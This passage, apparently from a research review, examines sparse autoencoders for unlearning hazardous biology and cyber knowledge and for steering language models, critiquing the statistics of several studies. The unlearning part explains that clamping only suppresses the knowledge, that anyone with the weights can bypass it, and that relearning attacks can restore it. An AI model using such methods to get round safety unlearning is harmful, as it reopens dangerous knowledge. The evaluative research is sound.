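Their main SAE had an L0 of 142, compared with about 59 for Farrell and colleagues', so L0 could have contributed. But another version of the method used an SAE with an L0 of 59 and still beat both RMU and the original method. For this version, the researchers searched the latents' automatic descriptions for "Biology" or "Cybersecurity" and took the top 20 results. The descriptions were useful in practice, although the researchers tried nine gate thresholds and reported the best. This result doesn't show that SAEs with higher automated interpretability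 scores would do better, because the researchers didn't compare SAEs with different scores.

The method may also remove more than intended. Many of the 20 biology latents have descriptions such as "Scientific terms and concepts related to biology", so clamping them could also damage knowledge of harmless biology. The biosecurity test wouldn't detect this, because its MMLU questions were chosen to be unrelated to biology. The standard unwanted and ordinary texts for this task also differ in many ways besides their subject, and *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) suggests that unlearning methods can exploit those differences. For example, a latent for the style of scientific papers would fire much more on research articles than on Wikipedia.

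Another test by Muhamed and colleagues is more reassuring. The model had to forget the Harry Potter books but keep what it had learned from a fan wiki about them. The SAE method lowered its score on knowledge of the books from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score on the wiki rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. RMU lowered the book score only to 32.6. The SAE method was less effective at stopping the model from reciting the books word for word, reducing such recitation by 45%.

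A comparison with simpler methods is still missing. The gate is a detector, and linear probes usually detect concepts better than SAE latents do. A linear probe that triggered a refusal, or steering along a single direction, might work just as well without an SAE. Farrell and colleagues proposed a comparison with ordinary steering, but Muhamed and colleagues compared their method only with fine-tuning and the earlier SAE method.

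*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) intervenes while the model runs. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses contrastive SAEs, so any gain from its method could come partly from the SAE itself. To test this, researchers would need to vary only the SAE, keeping the choice of latents and the intervention fixed.

### Suppressed answers and removed knowledge

Clamping changes activations but not weights, so the model still contains the knowledge. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the method may still be useful when people can reach a model only through a company's servers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the SAE.

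Wrong answers are sometimes a sign of suppression. In the case study, the clamped model assigned more than 99% probability to one wrong option, whereas a model that had lost the knowledge would be more likely to spread its probability across the options. Such a model would also be right in about 6 of the 24 orderings, and the clamped model was right in 5. For other questions and latents, the number of wrong orderings ranged from 2 to 24. Multiple-choice accuracy can't show whether a model has lost the knowledge or is being pushed towards another answer despite having it.

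*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* shows that suppressing one latent for French in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but not from understanding it. If the same is true of dangerous subjects, a model might stop giving direct answers about them while still using the knowledge in other tasks.

*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses SAEs to guide changes to the weights, partly because clamping gives limited protection against prompts designed to get around it. But changing the weights doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is gone either. Farrell and colleagues cite an experiment by Arditi and Chughtai in which removing a single direction from the activations of a model fine-tuned with RMU restored a significant part of the lost knowledge.

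Researchers test this by trying to teach the knowledge back, which is called a relearning attack. Muhamed and colleagues trained several versions of Gemma 2 2B on the WMDP-bio test questions for ten passes through the data:

- The RMU model recovered quickly, and eventually did better than the original model after the same training.
- With SAE clamping applied only afterwards, accuracy rose slowly.
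- With clamping active during the training as well, accuracy stayed near the level of guessing for about seven passes and then began to recover.
- When the researchers applied clamping to the RMU model, accuracy stayed near 25% throughout.

These results assume that the attacker can fine-tune the model but can't switch off the SAE. They also depend on the attacker's learning rate. When it was a tenth as high, accuracy barely changed for any version, including the RMU model.

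Training on the test questions makes the results harder to interpret, because a model can memorise the answers whether or not it still has the old knowledge. A more informative attack would train on some facts about the subject and test on others. If accuracy on the untrained facts rose sharply, the knowledge must have survived. Muhamed and colleagues cite work in which training on loosely related text brought back supposedly forgotten material, but they didn't run that kind of attack on their own method. They also used only one SAE in these tests, so we don't know whether one with better standard scores would delay relearning longer.

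## Do the scores predict success at steering a model?

SAEs with higher automated interpretability scores tend to steer models somewhat better, but the link is weak. SAEs with better loss recovered and explained variance tend to steer slightly worse. Choosing latents by their effect on the model's output improves steering a good deal, though a written instruction usually still works better.

### How researchers score steering

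To steer a model with an SAE, a researcher picks a latent and adds its direction to the activation x at one layer while the model writes:

x + αmd

Here d is the latent's direction, m is the latent's highest activation in a sample of text, and α is the steering factor. Steering has no effect if α is too small, and if α is too large, the output doesn't address the request or becomes repetitive.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced a test that penalises both failures. A language-model judge rates each steered reply 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and is fluent (F). The score is the harmonic mean:

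3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

For each concept they draw ten instructions, use five to choose α, and score the replies to the other five.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give some real replies from Gemma 2 9B, including these two:

| Latent | Request | Reply | C | I | F | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama | A guide to Beijing | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
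| Alcohol | "Good evening" in French | "Bonsoir", then a warning about drinking | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

As I approaches 0, 1/I grows without limit, so the harmonic mean shrinks to 0 whatever the other ratings are. An ordinary mean would give the guide to Beijing half marks, although it is useless to someone visiting Alabama. The harmonic mean also gives 0 to an otherwise perfect reply that never mentions the concept, so steering that has no effect scores 0.

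### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* is the most direct test of a standard score against a practical task. The researchers trained 90 SAEs, one for every combination of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), five architectures and six levels of L0. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents. For each SAE, they averaged the automated interpretability score and the AxBench score over 100 random latents. For AxBench, the concept to steer towards was the latent's automatic description.

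They measured agreement between the two scores with Kendall's tau. For every pair of SAEs, count +1 if the more interpretable one steers better and −1 if it steers worse, then take the average. Over 4,005 pairs, tau was 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, if the more interpretable SAE steers better in a share s of pairs, then tau = s − (1 − s), so

s = (1 + 0.298) ÷ 2 ≈ 65%

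Someone who chose between two of these SAEs by interpretability would pick the one that is worse for steering about a third of the time. The interval corresponds to picking the better one 58% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

The link was strongest at low L0:

| L0 | Kendall's tau | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.63 |
| 160 | 0.18 | −0.25 to 0.55 |
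| 320 | 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 |
| 820 | −0.05 | −0.44 to 0.38 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, so the intervals are wide. Only the first row is clearly above zero, and it stays significant after a correction for running six tests. The six rows average 0.17, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.36. That interval includes zero, so interpretability might not predict steering at all among SAEs with the same L0.

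Within each architecture, tau was between 0.32 and 0.42 for BatchTopK, ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU, but −0.20 for Gated. Each architecture had 18 SAEs, and the interval for Gated (−0.55 to 0.19) overlaps all the others, so its negative value may be due to chance.

The reconstruction scores did worse. Tau with steering was −0.24 for loss recovered and −0.20 for explained variance, and neither interval included zero. The SAE with the better loss recovered steered better in only about 38% of pairs. L0 could explain this, since a higher L0 improves reconstruction and may make individual latents worse for steering. Either way, these results give no reason to choose an SAE for steering based on its reconstruction scores.

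Interpretability scores were no better at predicting how well individual latents steer. Steering with only the most interpretable 10% of latents lowered the average steering score by 35% on Gemma 2 2B and 19% on Gemma 2 9B, but raised it by 10% on Qwen. One latent, described as firing on the symbol "pi", had a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of 0.

Both scores depend on automatic descriptions of the latents, so part of the positive link between them may only reflect how good the descriptions are. A wrong description lowers both scores, even if the latent steers strongly towards something else. A vague description can raise the steering score. The paper's example of a latent that is hard to interpret but steers well (interpretability score 0.57, steering score 1.32) has the description "words related to actions or processes in various contexts". Almost any fluent reply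 contains such words, so this latent might have scored well on steering without changing the model's output.

### Choosing latents by what they do

An automatic description is based on the texts that make a latent fire, but steering depends on what the latent's direction does to the model's output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the second property directly with an output score:

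1. Apply the model's final output step directly to the latent's direction, and list the 20 tokens it favours most.
2. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplify the latent strongly.
3. Record how highly the model now ranks the best-placed of those 20 tokens, and how much probability it gives that token.

In general, latents in early layers tracked the input, latents in late layers drove the output, and few did both. This helps explain why the automated interpretability score predicts steering so weakly. For example, one latent in an early layer fired on the word "primary" and had an output score near zero. Amplifying it made the model write "school" over and over, as if continuing from the word "primary". A latent in a later layer had an output score of 0.81 for words about hair, though it fired on other words. With moderate steering, the model wrote a coherent sentence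 about a girl with messy hair.

The researchers who trained the 90 SAEs tried a simpler measure that doesn't depend on which tokens a latent promotes. They amplified the latent after a neutral opening and recorded the change in −ln p, where p is the probability of the model's top next token. If p rises from 20% to 60%, the change is −ln 0.6 + ln 0.2 ≈ −1.1. Latents that caused a large change in either direction became candidates. They then steered with several sets of candidates and kept the best set for each SAE.

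The average AxBench scores were:

| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in the top token's probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper describes this as a 52.5% improvement over the output score, but the gains in the table are 41%, 37% and 13%, which average about 30%. The 52.5% figure matches the difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' average gains over the unselected score, which were 128% for the new method and 75% for the output score. Some of the improvement may also be luck, because keeping the best of several sets favours those that happened to score well.

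### Why the correlation disappeared

When the researchers repeated the comparison using the selected latents' steering scores, tau fell to 0.08 (interval −0.06 to 0.22), and the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 54% of pairs. They conclude that interpretability and steering performance are least closely related among the latents that matter most for control.

A narrower range of scores doesn't explain why the correlation vanished. Narrowing can weaken a correlation: height is a poor predictor of scoring among professional basketball players, partly because nearly all of them are tall. But here all 90 SAEs stayed in the comparison with their original interpretability scores, and the steering scores spread out. Averages for each combination of model and architecture ran from 0.11 to 0.19 before selection and from 0.14 to 0.52 after it.

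Noise is a more likely explanation. Before selection, each steering score was an average over 100 latents. After selection, it could be an average over as few as one to five latents from each end of the ranking. An average over five latents has √(100 ÷ 5) ≈ 4.5 times the sampling error of an average over 100, if the latents vary equally in both cases. Extra noise pulls a correlation towards zero even when the underlying relationship hasn't changed.

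The second comparison also pairs the interpretability of an SAE's random latents with the steering performance of its selected ones. To show that interpretability stops mattering among the best steering latents, the researchers would need to correlate the interpretability and steering scores of those same latents. Their plot of individual latents shows strong steering at almost every level of interpretability, which is evidence that the link is weak but doesn't show that it disappears.

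The first version of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reported a tau of −0.07 after selection, but it used the percentage gain in steering score instead of the score itself. These measures can rank SAEs differently, because an SAE that already steered well needs a larger absolute improvement to achieve the same percentage gain.

### Comparisons with prompting and simpler methods

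Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, taking every concept from the description of a Gemma Scope latent. The average steering score was 0.165 for SAEs, 0.615 for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, and 0.894 for prompting, in which a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

Even a very simple steering method did better than SAEs. It takes the model's average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts its average on texts without it, and uses the difference as the steering direction. This scored 0.239, using 144 examples per concept that cost less than a cent in total to generate.

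A good result on a detection benchmark is little reason to expect good steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the SAE latent that best detected each concept, the average detection AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.92, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Linear probes detected concepts slightly better than these latents, with an AUC of 0.94, but steered worse, with a score of 0.098.

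Wu and colleagues partly blamed the latents' descriptions for the poor SAE results. Arad and colleagues reran the SAE test on Gemma 2 9B and then dropped every latent with an output score below 0.1:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
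| SAE, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench figures. Their filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered run. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge caused the rest of the improvement.

When the filter removes a latent, it also removes that latent's concept. The last row therefore covers only the remaining concepts, which are easier for the SAE, while the scores for prompting and LoRA cover every concept. In a random sample of latents from all layers, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%, so the latent for a concept someone wants to steer towards may be among those removed.

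Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They matched latents to tags that people had put on posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting was still better. It also did better with these labels than before, probably because tags such as "baseball" are simpler than automatic descriptions, so some of the SAEs' gain may come from easier concepts. The same approach did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

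Adding the output-score filter to this method helped only modestly, so accurate labels may solve much of the same problem. L0 also seemed to make little difference. Jørgensen and Hansen contrast this with the study of 90 SAEs, but both results could be right, because that study's breakdown by L0 measured how well interpretability predicts steering, not whether SAEs with a low L0 steer better.

The judge makes mistakes too. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a latent for Spain, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept.

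More recent work combines many latents into one steering direction. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four such methods on changing sentiment, reducing toxic text, and resolving conflicts between a model's memory and the text it is given. All four beat the difference of averages on all three tasks with Llama 2 7B, and on sentiment and toxicity with Gemma 2 2B.

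These methods choose latents by how differently they fire on examples with and without the desired behaviour, but this difference does not reliably predict how well they steer either. Liu and colleagues made 32 sets of latents, each combining the top 50 with another 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100. Including latents with similar directions raised success rates by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points.

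In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B with 100 latents at a time to make it ask a particular kind of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. Steering beat prompting on five of the seven kinds. However, Morise reports the best result over many steering strengths, and prompting has no equivalent setting to tune, so the comparison favours the SAE.
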